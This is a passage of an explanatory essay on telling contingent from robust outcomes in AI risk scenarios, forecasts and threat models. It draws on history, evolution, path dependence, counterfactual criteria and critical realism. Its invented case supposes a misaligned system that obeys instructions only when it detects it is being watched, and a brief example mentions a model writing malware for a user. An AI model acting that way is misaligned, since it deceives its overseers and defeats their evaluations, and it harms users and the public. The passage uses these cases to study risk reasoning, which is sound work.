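# Contingency and Multiple Paths in Scenarios and Threat Models of Advanced AI

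## What scenarios, forecasts and threat models claim

Writers on the risks of advanced AI (systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work) usually present those risks as a sequence of events. A company trains a new system, the system turns out to have a dangerous ability, someone misuses it or loses control of it, and a disaster follows. These accounts range from book-length narratives, such as *AI 2027* (2025), to diagrams in company safety policies. Most describe a single course of events, although the outcome depends on conditions that could turn out otherwise.

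An outcome is contingent if a slight change in some earlier condition, event or choice would have changed it, as with the result of a coin toss. It is robust if it would follow from many different earlier conditions, as when a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If an AI catastrophe depends on one decision, effort should go into getting that decision right, but if the catastrophe is robust, a better decision at that point may only change how it happens.

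Several fields have methods for telling the two apart. Historians compare what happened with what nearly happened. Critical realists, a school in the philosophy of science, reason back from an outcome to the causes that could produce it. Corporate planners write sets of scenarios, risk analysts draw trees of causes, and forecasters assign probabilities to the branches. These methods produce different kinds of claims, and a reader who mistakes one kind for another will test it the wrong way.

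### An invented case

Suppose an AI developer leads its nearest rival by a few months. Its staff find signs that its newest system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In some tests, the system follows its instructions only when there are cues that someone is watching, though a flaw in the tests could produce the same pattern. The leadership must decide whether to pause work on it. A pause would give the staff time to find out what is wrong but would use up some or all of the lead.

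A forecast might put the chance that an AI developer will pause within sixty days at 30%. A scenario might describe how that pause could come about, from the first odd test result to the board meeting. A threat model might set out how the system could cause serious harm if the developer carries on.

### What would make each claim wrong

A forecast is a claim about how likely a future event is, or when it will happen, and what happens determines whether it was right, however good the reasoning behind it. Wack (1985), who had run much of the planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, gives an example in *Scenarios*, his account of that work. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the United States economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

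Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a developer will pause, neither outcome refutes the forecast. Such forecasts can only be tested as a group, by checking whether about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance happen. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a prediction's skill as its success against observations, and adds that no single measure captures it. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviewed the available tools for studying the future of AI and found none that predicts reliably. He argues that expert surveys show which beliefs are common now but are not calibrated predictions, because every respondent could be wrong in the same way.

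A scenario describes how a future could come about from stated starting conditions. Under the IPCC definition, scenarios are based on a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions and are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario is therefore not mistaken just because the future it describes does not happen. It is flawed if a starting condition is false, two assumptions cannot both hold, or a step does not follow from the one before. For example, a scenario contradicts itself if the developer keeps a three-month lead throughout but the rival releases an equal system in the second month.

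A projection falls between the two. It makes a conditional claim, such as that the rival will catch up if the developer pauses for six months. Nobody can test that claim unless the developer pauses that long.

One objection is that a claim so hard to refute is easy to make. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) concede that readers can see such accounts as anecdotes, and therefore as bad science. They defend the storyline, which they define as a physically self-consistent sequence of events with no prior probability attached. One of their examples is a flood in Switzerland in October 2011. A cold front arrived on 8 October, and snow piled up in the Alps over the next two days. On 10 October a warm front followed, along with a narrow band of very moist air. Rain fell on the fresh snow, the snow melted, and floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. The weather models had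 not forecast the event, but a meteorologist can still check every step in the sequence, and engineers can use it to decide where to build a dyke.

The flood is also an example of a pathway, which is one causal sequence from starting conditions to an outcome. (Climate researchers use the word more loosely, for any course of a system over time.) A pathway exists only if each step can bring about the next, so showing that one step cannot is enough to refute the claim that it exists. A branch point is a moment at which a pathway can continue in more than one way. The board meeting in the invented case looks like one, but it would not be if the directors had already made up their minds, or if the company's lenders would overrule them whatever they decided.

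A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. In computer security, the threat is normally an attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that "threat modelling" implies such an actor, while some AI risks have none. He notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead because of the security meaning. The definition given here covers risks with and without an attacker. Chin's own sketches list a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, which can be used for medicine as well as for killing; the event is the release of an agent; the consequence is mass injury and death.

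A threat model is wrong if some barrier blocks a step that it treats as open, even if no disaster has tested it. One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the developer in some circumstances to do a new round of threat modelling and check whether the catastrophe is really achievable or whether barriers remain. According to the framework, the path to catastrophe is often very complex and involves much outside the AI model. A threat model may therefore also fail by omission, because it may describe one route correctly but miss another, which is then left unguarded.

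### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

The word "could" causes much of the confusion about these claims. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) sorts futures by how people judge them. Possible futures might happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. Plausible futures could happen given how we currently understand the world to work. Probable futures are likely, usually because current trends point to them. These classes are nested, so every probable future is also plausible and possible. Preferred futures are those that people think ought to happen, and they can fall anywhere from the expected to the outlandish.

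Voros stresses that these are judgements made in the present and that they change. The first Moon landing moved through most of his categories, from preposterous to projected, before it happened.

A scenario is normally presented as plausible, while a forecast gives a probability. A threat model describes a future that is plausible and bad, but it may also be improbable. Voros calls events of low probability and very large impact "wildcards". Critics who object that the harm is unlikely may be right without refuting the threat model, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify precautions. People can also confuse a desirable future with a probable one. Many would like a future in which the developer pauses and all its rivals follow, and that future is plausible, but neither fact makes it probable.

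### Two reasons for describing several paths

An author may describe several paths because the outcome depends on events that have not yet happened, or because the outcome is already fixed by causes the author does not know. A diagram of the paths looks the same in both cases.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) draws a closely related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which risk analysts usually call epistemic. Before a fair coin is tossed, uncertainty about the result is aleatory, and further study will not reduce it. Once the coin has landed under a cup, the uncertainty is epistemic, and lifting the cup resolves it.

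Wack gives planners the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges basin, which will cause flooding at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. A resident of Benares who has not heard about the rain might write two scenarios for the coming week, one with a flood and one without. Both would be reasonable, but the rain has already ruled out the second, so news from upstream would help the resident more than an extra scenario.

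The invented case involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether the system is misaligned is already a fact after training, and better tests may reveal it. The rival's progress is also a fact, but the information is on someone else's computers. The board's vote is still open. Arguments, evidence and pressure can shift it, unlike a coin toss, which is why people who want to influence events care about this kind of fork.

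*Storylines* makes a similar distinction for the climate. Future emissions depend on human choices, whereas the atmosphere's response to given emissions is a physical matter that scientists know imperfectly. A related article, *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, argues that epistemic uncertainties concern something determinate, so there is no need to assign them probabilities, which can give an illusion of objectivity. It argues that a few self-consistent storylines represent these uncertainties more honestly. That conclusion is open to dispute, since odds can express a degree of belief even when the result is fixed, as when a gambler offers odds on the coin under the cup.

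The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is also unclear. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, treat them as matters of degree that can combine in one judgement. In machine learning, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* shows that the definitions themselves conflict. In its test case, belief is split between two models that contradict each other. One school's definition makes the epistemic uncertainty close to zero because only two candidates are left, which a rival school disputes. For a scenario writer, it is usually enough to ask the rough question of whether anything that happens from now on could still change the outcome.

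### Why a list of alternatives is not enough

Describing two possible outcomes does not show that the result is contingent. Wack objected on practical grounds that most scenarios only put numbers on the alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. His own team had begun that way in France, where they combined large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil regime to get four scenarios. These led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* quotes Wack as saying that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world".

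The missing part is the condition that determines which alternative happens. To show contingency, an author has to name that condition and argue that it could take more than one value and that the outcome depends on it. "The developer may pause or carry on" meets none of these requirements. "The board will pause if it believes the rival is six months behind, and carry on if it believes the gap is three weeks" meets most of them and gives readers a specific claim to dispute.

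For the invented case the main conditions are these:

| Condition | Favours a pause | Favours carrying on | When the board meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | Different tests give the same signs | A flaw in one test could explain everything | Partly open: more tests could change it |
| Flow of information | The staff who found the signs report directly to the board | Managers soften the report on its way up | Already a fact; the board may not know it |
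| Size of the lead | The rival is six months behind | The rival is three weeks behind | Already a fact, known roughly |
| The rival's response | The rival would also pause, and outsiders could verify it | The rival would press on | Open |
| Authority to decide | A safety committee can stop the work | The chief executive decides, under pressure from investors | Known |
| Cost of a pause | An older system can serve customers meanwhile | New funding depends on a launch date | Partly open |
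| Law and government | A rule requires a halt on such evidence | Officials urge speed | Partly open |
| Prospect of a remedy | Researchers have a plan to find the fault | Nobody knows how they would use the time | Unknown until they try |

The table leaves out the system's actual state because the board can respond only to the evidence it has. The board may therefore pause a sound system because of alarming test results, or fail to pause a misaligned one because its results are clean. What happens after the decision, however, depends heavily on the system's actual state.

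The decision would be robust if the board would carry on under every realistic combination of these conditions, and the other branch in the diagram would then not be a realistic path. A contingent decision can also lead to a robust outcome. If the rival will finish a system with the same fault three months later, a pause by one developer may change little except who suffers the accident first.

### The arithmetic of detail

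Each step that an author adds to a pathway makes it more specific, and a more specific story can never be more probable than a less specific one that contains it. Take five steps in the invented case. The signs survive a second round of tests; the report reaches the board intact; the board orders a pause; the rival does not overtake during it; the staff find the fault and correct it. Let each step be 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole sequence is

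0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. With ten such steps it is about 11%. Many readers feel the opposite, that detail makes a story more believable.

The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" matters, because if each of the five events instead had an overall probability of 80%, and we didn't know how they depend on one another, the chance that all five occur could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if a common cause made them all happen together, such as a cautious management that tests thoroughly, listens to its staff and plans its pauses well.

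The most likely single path can still be unlikely. If a scenario has ten branch points with two continuations each, and the usual continuation always has an 80% chance whatever has gone before, there are 1,024 possible paths. The path that takes the usual continuation every time is the most likely, with a probability of about 11%. The next most likely paths, which depart from it exactly once, have about 2.7% each. The most likely number of departures is two, so an author who picks the likeliest continuation at every branch point will probably describe a history with fewer unusual turns than the real one will have.

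A low probability for each path doesn't make the outcome improbable, because the probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate paths to it. A catastrophe with six mutually exclusive routes of 5% each has a probability of 30%. The IPCC calls its concentration pathways "representative" because each is only one of many scenarios that would lead to the same warming influence on the atmosphere. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one AI scenario and gets 2% has shown that this scenario is unlikely to happen as described, but would also need to consider the other routes to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

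Sceptics can misuse the multiplication too, because the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the scenario. If an author splits an 80% step into two, each part should get about 89% to keep the product at 80%. A critic who splits five 80% steps into ten and still gives each one 80% lowers the total from 33% to 11% without any new evidence.

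## How historians tell contingent outcomes from robust ones

Historians have only one past to study, so they cannot count how often an outcome would recur if the same period ran again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed imagining that we could rewind the history of life to some distant date, erase everything that came after, and let it play again. If every replay resembled the original, what happened more or less had to happen, but Gould expected the replays to differ radically.

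Gould's main example comes from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed more than 500 million years old. It preserves many kinds of animal, most of which left no descendants. One survivor, *Pikaia*, may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. If the survivors were better adapted than the rest, a replay of evolution would produce the same survivors. Gould thought the extinction was closer to a lottery among animals that were about equally well adapted, so *Pikaia* could have died out, and people would never have existed.

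### Two senses of contingency

In some passages Gould replays the tape from an identical starting point, and in others he first alters an early event "ever so slightly". The philosopher of biology John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), separates two claims in these descriptions. Unpredictability means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and causal dependence means that different starting points lead to different outcomes. Whales show causal dependence, while the marble in the bowl does not. Whales are legless like fish, but they still carry small pelvic bones because their ancestors walked on four legs. Beatty also combines the two claims by calling a sequence contingent if the earlier states were necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but not enough to guarantee it.

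Suppose the board in the invented case is certain to pause with a six-month lead and to carry on with a three-week lead. Its decision depends on the lead, but anyone who knows the lead can predict the decision, and people who want a pause can try to change the lead beforehand. If the vote could instead go either way regardless of the lead, people who want a pause need a plan for both results.

Biologists can run some replays as experiments. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same clone and kept them in identical conditions. Their growth medium contained citrate, which *E. coli* could not use as food under those conditions. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reported that none of the other eleven had done so after 30 years.

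That population might have gained the ability through one very rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve, or earlier changes might have made the ability easier to evolve. Lenski's team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw the population's ancestors and run its evolution again. Beatty recounts in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, that the ability evolved repeatedly. Blount and colleagues (2008), who ran these replays, found that it evolved more often from later samples than from earlier ones. The ability therefore depended on the population's history and became more likely to evolve over time.

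The body types of Caribbean lizards are a more robust outcome. No *Anolis* species lives on more than one of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, yet each island has a short-legged kind that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged kind that runs on tree trunks and the ground. Losos and colleagues, whose study Beatty reviews, treated the islands as a natural experiment in replaying evolution. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues more generally that individual mutations can be unpredictable while evolution is partly predictable at higher levels and over long periods.

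An outcome can depend on earlier steps and still be repeatable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports extreme parallelism between populations, along with frequent cases in which a mutation helped only because of earlier ones. A historian who shows that each step depended on the one before has therefore not shown that the outcome could have been different.

### Contingency as a matter of degree

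In *Historical Contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. On this account, an event can have causes at every step and still be highly contingent. Historians can also say that human action makes a difference without settling whether people have free will.

A historian might list twenty small changes that could have occurred in the month before a war and judge, for each one, whether the war would still have broken out. A war that would have broken out in eighteen of the cases was fairly robust, while one that would have broken out in only four was highly contingent. The counts depend on the historian's judgement, including about which changes were small and possible.

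Whether an outcome counts as contingent or robust also depends on how the historian describes it. Ben-Menahem's later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability and relates them to how events are described. A war between European powers before 1920 could have come about in more ways than a war that began with a shooting in Sarajevo. Likewise, "some company builds a system that exceeds people at most intellectual work" is more robust than "this company builds it in 2028". Two authors can seem to disagree about contingency when they describe the future at different levels of detail.

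Beatty thinks sensitivity explains how a small difference grows, but not how it arose. Someone who restarts the tape with *Pikaia* already dead has assumed that it could have died, which is what needs showing. Gould's main version restarts before the extinction, with all the animals alive, and leaves their survival to chance. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* instead holds that the issue is whether all or most of the possible paths converge on the present, and that historians can meaningfully speak of possible paths even in a deterministic world. Historians should still show, as Beatty requires, that the change they imagine was a real possibility at the time, but they can do so without settling whether the world is deterministic.

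### Path dependence and two urns

Path dependence is a process in which early events narrow what can happen later. The Pólya urn is a simple model of it from probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

The first draw is red or blue with equal probability. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next draw is also red is 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues in a row also have a probability of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls among its four. This pattern continues, so when the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

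In any single run, though, the share of red settles. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%. If the urn later holds 50 balls of each colour, the next draw moves the share by only half a percentage point. *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (2015), which uses the urn to model the market shares of competing platforms, notes that the range of possible shares narrows even though the rule never changes.

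Under a different rule, each drawn ball goes back with an extra ball of the opposite colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds one red and two blue balls. The next draw is more likely to be blue, which would add a red ball and restore the balance. Surpluses of either colour therefore tend to shrink, and the share of red settles near one half.

| | Add the same colour | Add the opposite colour |
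|---|---|---|
| Chance of two red and two blue after two draws | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of 45 to 55 red balls out of 100 | 11% | About 94% |
| Average number of red balls out of 100 if the first draw was red | 67 | 49.99 |
| Average number of red balls out of 100 if the first draw was blue | 33 | 50.01 |

The last two rows show how much the first draw matters. In the Pólya urn, it changes the expected result by a third of all the balls, and in the other urn by almost nothing. But in a single run of either urn, the share wobbles at first and then holds steady, so a stable outcome is not evidence of a robust one. To tell the urns apart, an observer needs to see several runs or find out which ball goes back.

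Economists call the self-reinforcing case increasing returns: the more people adopt a technology, the more attractive it becomes to the next person. *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016) explains that small early fluctuations accumulate under increasing returns but cancel out under decreasing returns. If the feedback is strong enough, one technology takes the whole market. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes a version in which a technology's chance of being adopted next is proportional to its current share raised to a power greater than one. With a power of two, a technology with 60% of the market and a single rival wins about 69% of new customers. A monopoly eventually forms, so that outcome is robust, but which technology wins is contingent because it depends partly on chance.

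W. Brian Arthur, who collected his papers on the subject in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), also built a model in which customers arrive in random order, half of them preferring technology A and half preferring B. If this preference is worth one unit to each customer and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.01 to its value, then once B leads by more than 100 adopters, every later customer chooses B, even those who prefer A. Until either technology gets that far ahead, A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each customer, and it takes about 10,000 customers on average for either to get 100 ahead. If each adopter adds only 0.005, the threshold doubles to 200 and the average wait rises to about 40,000 customers.

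*Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters and found that lock-in often failed to occur when the feedback was halved. *Dynamic modeling of competing technology designs, pricing and consumer dynamics* (2007) explains that under diminishing returns, customers switch away from a technology that gets too far ahead, which limits its lead. An author who claims lock-in should therefore say how strong the feedback is and how long it has to work before a new technology replaces both competitors. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that AI models, software tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills now reinforce one another. That is a reason to expect path dependence, but the feedback may not outlast the rapid replacement of AI models.

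### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known historical example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that typists learned the QWERTY layout because employers owned QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He also accepted that August Dvorak's 1930s layout was faster. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that the gain would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

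Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had apparently been involved. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout took about a month to regain their old speed, then gained less from further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced rival layouts in the 1880s and 1890s. In a later article they distinguished three kinds of path dependence: harmless cases, cases that people regret only with hindsight, and cases in which people could have known of a better option and switched to it at reasonable cost. They argued that only the last kind counts as a market failure, and that economists had few convincing examples of it.

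Their evidence weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard more than the claim that its keyboard became standard by accident. If several layouts are about equally fast, efficiency has little effect on which one becomes standard, and small early events have more. Someone who argues that an AI design became standard by accident therefore needs separate evidence to claim that it is also worse than the alternatives.

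### Finding critical junctures without hindsight

Historians who study institutions use the term "critical juncture" for a moment that sets off a path-dependent process. They risk picking such moments because they know what followed. In *The Legacies of Liberalism* (2001), James Mahoney defines a critical juncture as a point at which people choose one option from two or more, after which it becomes steadily harder to return to the point where the other options were open. In an earlier article, *Path Dependence in Historical Sociology* (2000), he says the event that starts the process must be contingent, meaning that existing theory could not have predicted it from the conditions before it.

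To identify a contingent moment without relying on hindsight, a historian describes the conditions before the choice, lists the options open at that time, and asks what the best available theories would have predicted. If people did something else, and a self-reinforcing process then made their choice hard to undo, the moment counts as contingent. The method's weakness is that the answer depends on the theories used, and a better theory might make the surprising choice look predictable.

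Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period is short compared with how long the effects of those choices last. They recommend that historians use records from the time to establish who could decide, which options those people considered and which were politically feasible, and then work out where each option would have led.

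Under this definition, a juncture need not produce any change. If the board in the invented case votes four to three to carry on, work continues as before and later histories may not mention the meeting. Capoccia and Kelemen would still count it as a critical juncture if a pause would have changed what followed. They treat such near misses as important evidence, which historians will overlook if they look only at moments of visible change. A close vote is not enough, however. If the rival's system has the same fault, the meeting was a juncture for the company, but a pause would have made little difference to the world.

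*Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* finds that scholars use "contingency" to mean chance and unpredictability, but also free choice. They can therefore misunderstand each other about, for example, a leader who freely chose to do what everyone expected.

### Testing a counterfactual

These methods all depend on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if some condition had been different. Many historians reject them as speculation. *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014) considers three defences of counterfactuals and argues that at least one is sound, namely that they help historians weigh causes. A historian who calls one cause of a war more important than another is partly claiming that its absence would have made more difference.

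Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), give six criteria for judging counterfactual claims. These can be applied to the American decision to give up biological weapons, which Jonathan Tucker documents in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). In the spring of 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. On 25 November, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks. The counterfactual to test is that, without Laird's request, the United States would still have had an offensive biological weapons programme in 1975.

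| Criterion | Laird makes no request |
|---|---|
| Clarity: state the changed condition and the outcome | Passes: one request, one programme, one date |
| Logical consistency: the connecting steps must fit each other and the changed condition | Weak: other pressures for a review remain |
| Minimal rewrite: alter as few known facts as possible | Passes: only the request disappears |
| Consistency with theory: the steps fit well-supported theories | Passes: agencies seldom close their own programmes unprompted |
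| Consistency with statistics: the steps fit known frequencies | Unclear: there are few comparable cases |
| Projectability: the steps imply further facts that someone can check | Testable: other programmes should also have lasted until an outsider forced a review |

A scenario in which Laird makes no request and no review takes place has a problem with logical consistency. Nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, members of Congress were asking questions, and Britain was proposing a treaty against biological weapons. Any of these could have led to a review without Laird, so his request was probably not decisive.

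Military need left room for more than one choice about biological weapons, so the decisions of particular leaders and institutions mattered. A country with nuclear weapons arguably had little use for biological ones, but projectability counts against the claim that this made the decision itself robust. If it had, other nuclear powers should have given up biological weapons too. Britain had already ended its offensive programme in the 1950s, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

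*Scenarios and Counterfactuals as Modal Narratives* (Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues, 2009) treats counterfactual histories and scenarios as one kind of narrative, concerned with what is possible rather than what happened. On that view, scenario authors can use the historian's criteria. A minimal rewrite becomes a scenario that starts from the real present and adds few unexplained changes, and logical consistency means following each change through to everything else it would affect. The comparison is limited because historians can check an imagined path against a record of what happened, and no such record exists yet for the future.

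### The case that competition selects the outcome

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has made the main case against stressing contingency in technology. He was responding to social constructivists, scholars who study how people argue over, design and adopt technologies. They found many dead ends and rival designs, and concluded that even the bicycle could have looked different. They dismissed the idea that technology develops by its own logic, which they called technological determinism.

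In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe grants that nobody has to use a new technology. But if one group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to those that have. Over time the technology spreads, even if most groups would have preferred to do without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises his earlier academic argument similarly, saying that competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time.

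Suppose twenty states decide independently whether to adopt a new weapon, each has a 90% chance of refusing, and one adopter is enough to make the rest follow. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The weapon therefore spreads in about 88% of cases, even though each state would probably have refused it. Its spread is fairly robust, but which state adopts it first is contingent.

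Nothing in this process favours technologies that are good for people. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Dafoe's evidence is mainly large-scale patterns that no individual seems to control. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead. Some technologies also have to come before others. For example, it is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal. These patterns count against the idea that history is simply the sum of what people try to achieve. They are weaker evidence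 that competition is the cause, since chip makers also planned together around the expected rate of progress. Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence in technology are overstated, but he left academia partly because he believes that who is present at pivotal moments matters a great deal.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the argument from competition to AI. It says that states could restrain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because conventional weapons served most of the same purposes, whereas AI has no substitute. AI also offers both economic and military advantages, so economic rivalry would drive its development even if armies agreed to stop. Biological weapons fit this argument only in part, since the Soviet Union continued its programme despite having a substitute. The argument also treats AI as a single technology, but a state could give up one kind of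 system, such as one that acts without supervision, and use another. Whether the state would then lose out to its competitors depends on how much worse the alternative performs.

Other scholars dispute technological determinism more broadly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), which argues that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects examples of societies that took unexpected technological paths, such as Cahokia in North America, which was complex and hierarchical but had no writing. He warns that if determinists dismiss every such case as not a true technological civilisation, no evidence could count against their view.

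Maas's examples show that societies do not all develop in the same order. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's mechanism, which predicts variety among societies isolated from strong rivals. Maas also points out that states with advanced technology sometimes fell to rivals that lacked it, as in the collapse of the eastern Mediterranean Bronze Age. Those defeats are more direct evidence against the mechanism.

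### What evidence would separate the two views

Constructivists and determinists can both be right if they are explaining different things. A constructivist explanation of the bicycle's shape does not contradict a determinist explanation of why transport gets faster. A fair test of the two views has to fix the outcome, period and scale before anyone looks at the cases, and it has to include societies that refused a technology as well as those that adopted it.

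The most useful evidence is what happened to states that refused an advantageous technology. If Dafoe is right, states under heavy pressure from rivals should adopt useful technologies sooner, and those that hold out should lose ground or give in. Japan fits this pattern. It had no serious foreign rival for about two centuries and let its firearms fall behind, then rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. It would count strongly against Dafoe if many states refused an advantageous technology and still prospered for generations beside rivals that used it.

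Historians can also look for events in which chance removed one person and left the surrounding conditions much the same. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders, because luck often decides whether an attack succeeds. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, which is good evidence that individuals can change political institutions. For technology, historians could similarly check whether an invention arrived later when a leading inventor died early. If other teams reached it at about the same time anyway, the invention was robust.

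Before a pause by a leading AI developer, researchers could estimate when the field would reach a certain capability. They could then check whether rivals reached it on that date, whether customers and staff moved to those rivals, and whether other developers also slowed down. If another company reached the capability on time, competition had made up for the pause. A delay across the whole field would suggest that the developer's choice had affected more than its own position, provided that nothing else, such as a chip shortage, had slowed everyone at once. In open systems, other causes often block or mask a mechanism, so one pause would not be conclusive.

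## Critical realism and explanation without prediction

Rivalry can push an AI developer to hurry while a law slows it down, and anyone who looks only at the developer's release dates may conclude that rivalry has no effect. Critical realism, which the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar founded with *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), offers a way to explain events when causes counteract each other, including events that nobody could have predicted.

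### The real, the actual and the empirical

Bhaskar concluded from how experiments work that laws of nature describe how things tend to act, and that an experiment reveals a tendency by keeping other influences away. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, and they landed together. On Earth, air slows the feather, so a physicist who wants the same result has to pump the air out of a chamber first. If a law were only a regular sequence of events, the physicist would create the law by switching on the pump and end it by letting the air back in. Physicists assume instead that gravity pulls on the feather with or without air.

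He therefore distinguished three domains. The empirical consists of the events that people observe. The actual consists of all events, observed or not. The real includes all of these events, along with the structures of things and the powers those structures give them, even if the powers are never used. Suppose an AI model can write working malware. That ability is real before anyone asks for it. If the model writes malware for a user who tells nobody, the event is actual, and if the developer then finds it in the logs, it is also empirical. A list of reported incidents therefore omits incidents that nobody noticed and abilities that nothing has yet triggered.

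### Tendencies in open systems

A mechanism is a causal process that tends to produce an effect when triggered and not blocked. It can have this tendency even if the effect rarely occurs. The weight of a building tends to bring it down, yet most buildings stand for decades because their walls and beams hold them up. If a building collapses after sixty years because a beam has rotted, an engineer will mention both the beam and the weight in explaining the collapse, even though the weight was there the whole time.

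According to Bhaskar, a mechanism produces a regular sequence of events only if outside influences are absent or constant and nothing inside the system changes in kind. The feather in the vacuum chamber comes close to meeting both conditions. A company meets neither, since governments and rivals act on it from outside and its own staff learn, quarrel and leave. In an open system like this, a mechanism may be inactive, another mechanism may block its effect, or a different one may produce the same effect. A rule such as "whenever a rival catches up, the company cuts its testing" will therefore have exceptions, even if rivalry always adds pressure to cut testing.

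Bhaskar at first wrote as if every system were either open or closed. Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish political economist who applies critical realism to the study of the future, treats openness as a matter of degree. In *Exploring Possible, Likely and Desirable Global Futures* (2010), he points out that even the solar system, Bhaskar's example of a natural closed system, is not fully closed, because nearby stars disturb the orbits of its comets. A fully open system would have no order, so anything could happen next.

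Limited predictions are therefore possible, and they are often good enough. In *World Politics, Critical Realism and the Future of Humanity* (Patomäki and Morgan, 2023), an interview by the economist Jamie Morgan, Patomäki gives the example of winter in Helsinki. Nobody can say months ahead how cold a particular January day will be, but the maximum will be between 5 and −20 degrees Celsius, and most likely between 0 and −10. Shops can order coats on that basis. Patomäki argues that prediction fails when a system is too large or complex, the period is too long, or random events can greatly affect the outcome. The development of AI over several decades arguably has all of these features.

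### Why explanation and prediction come apart

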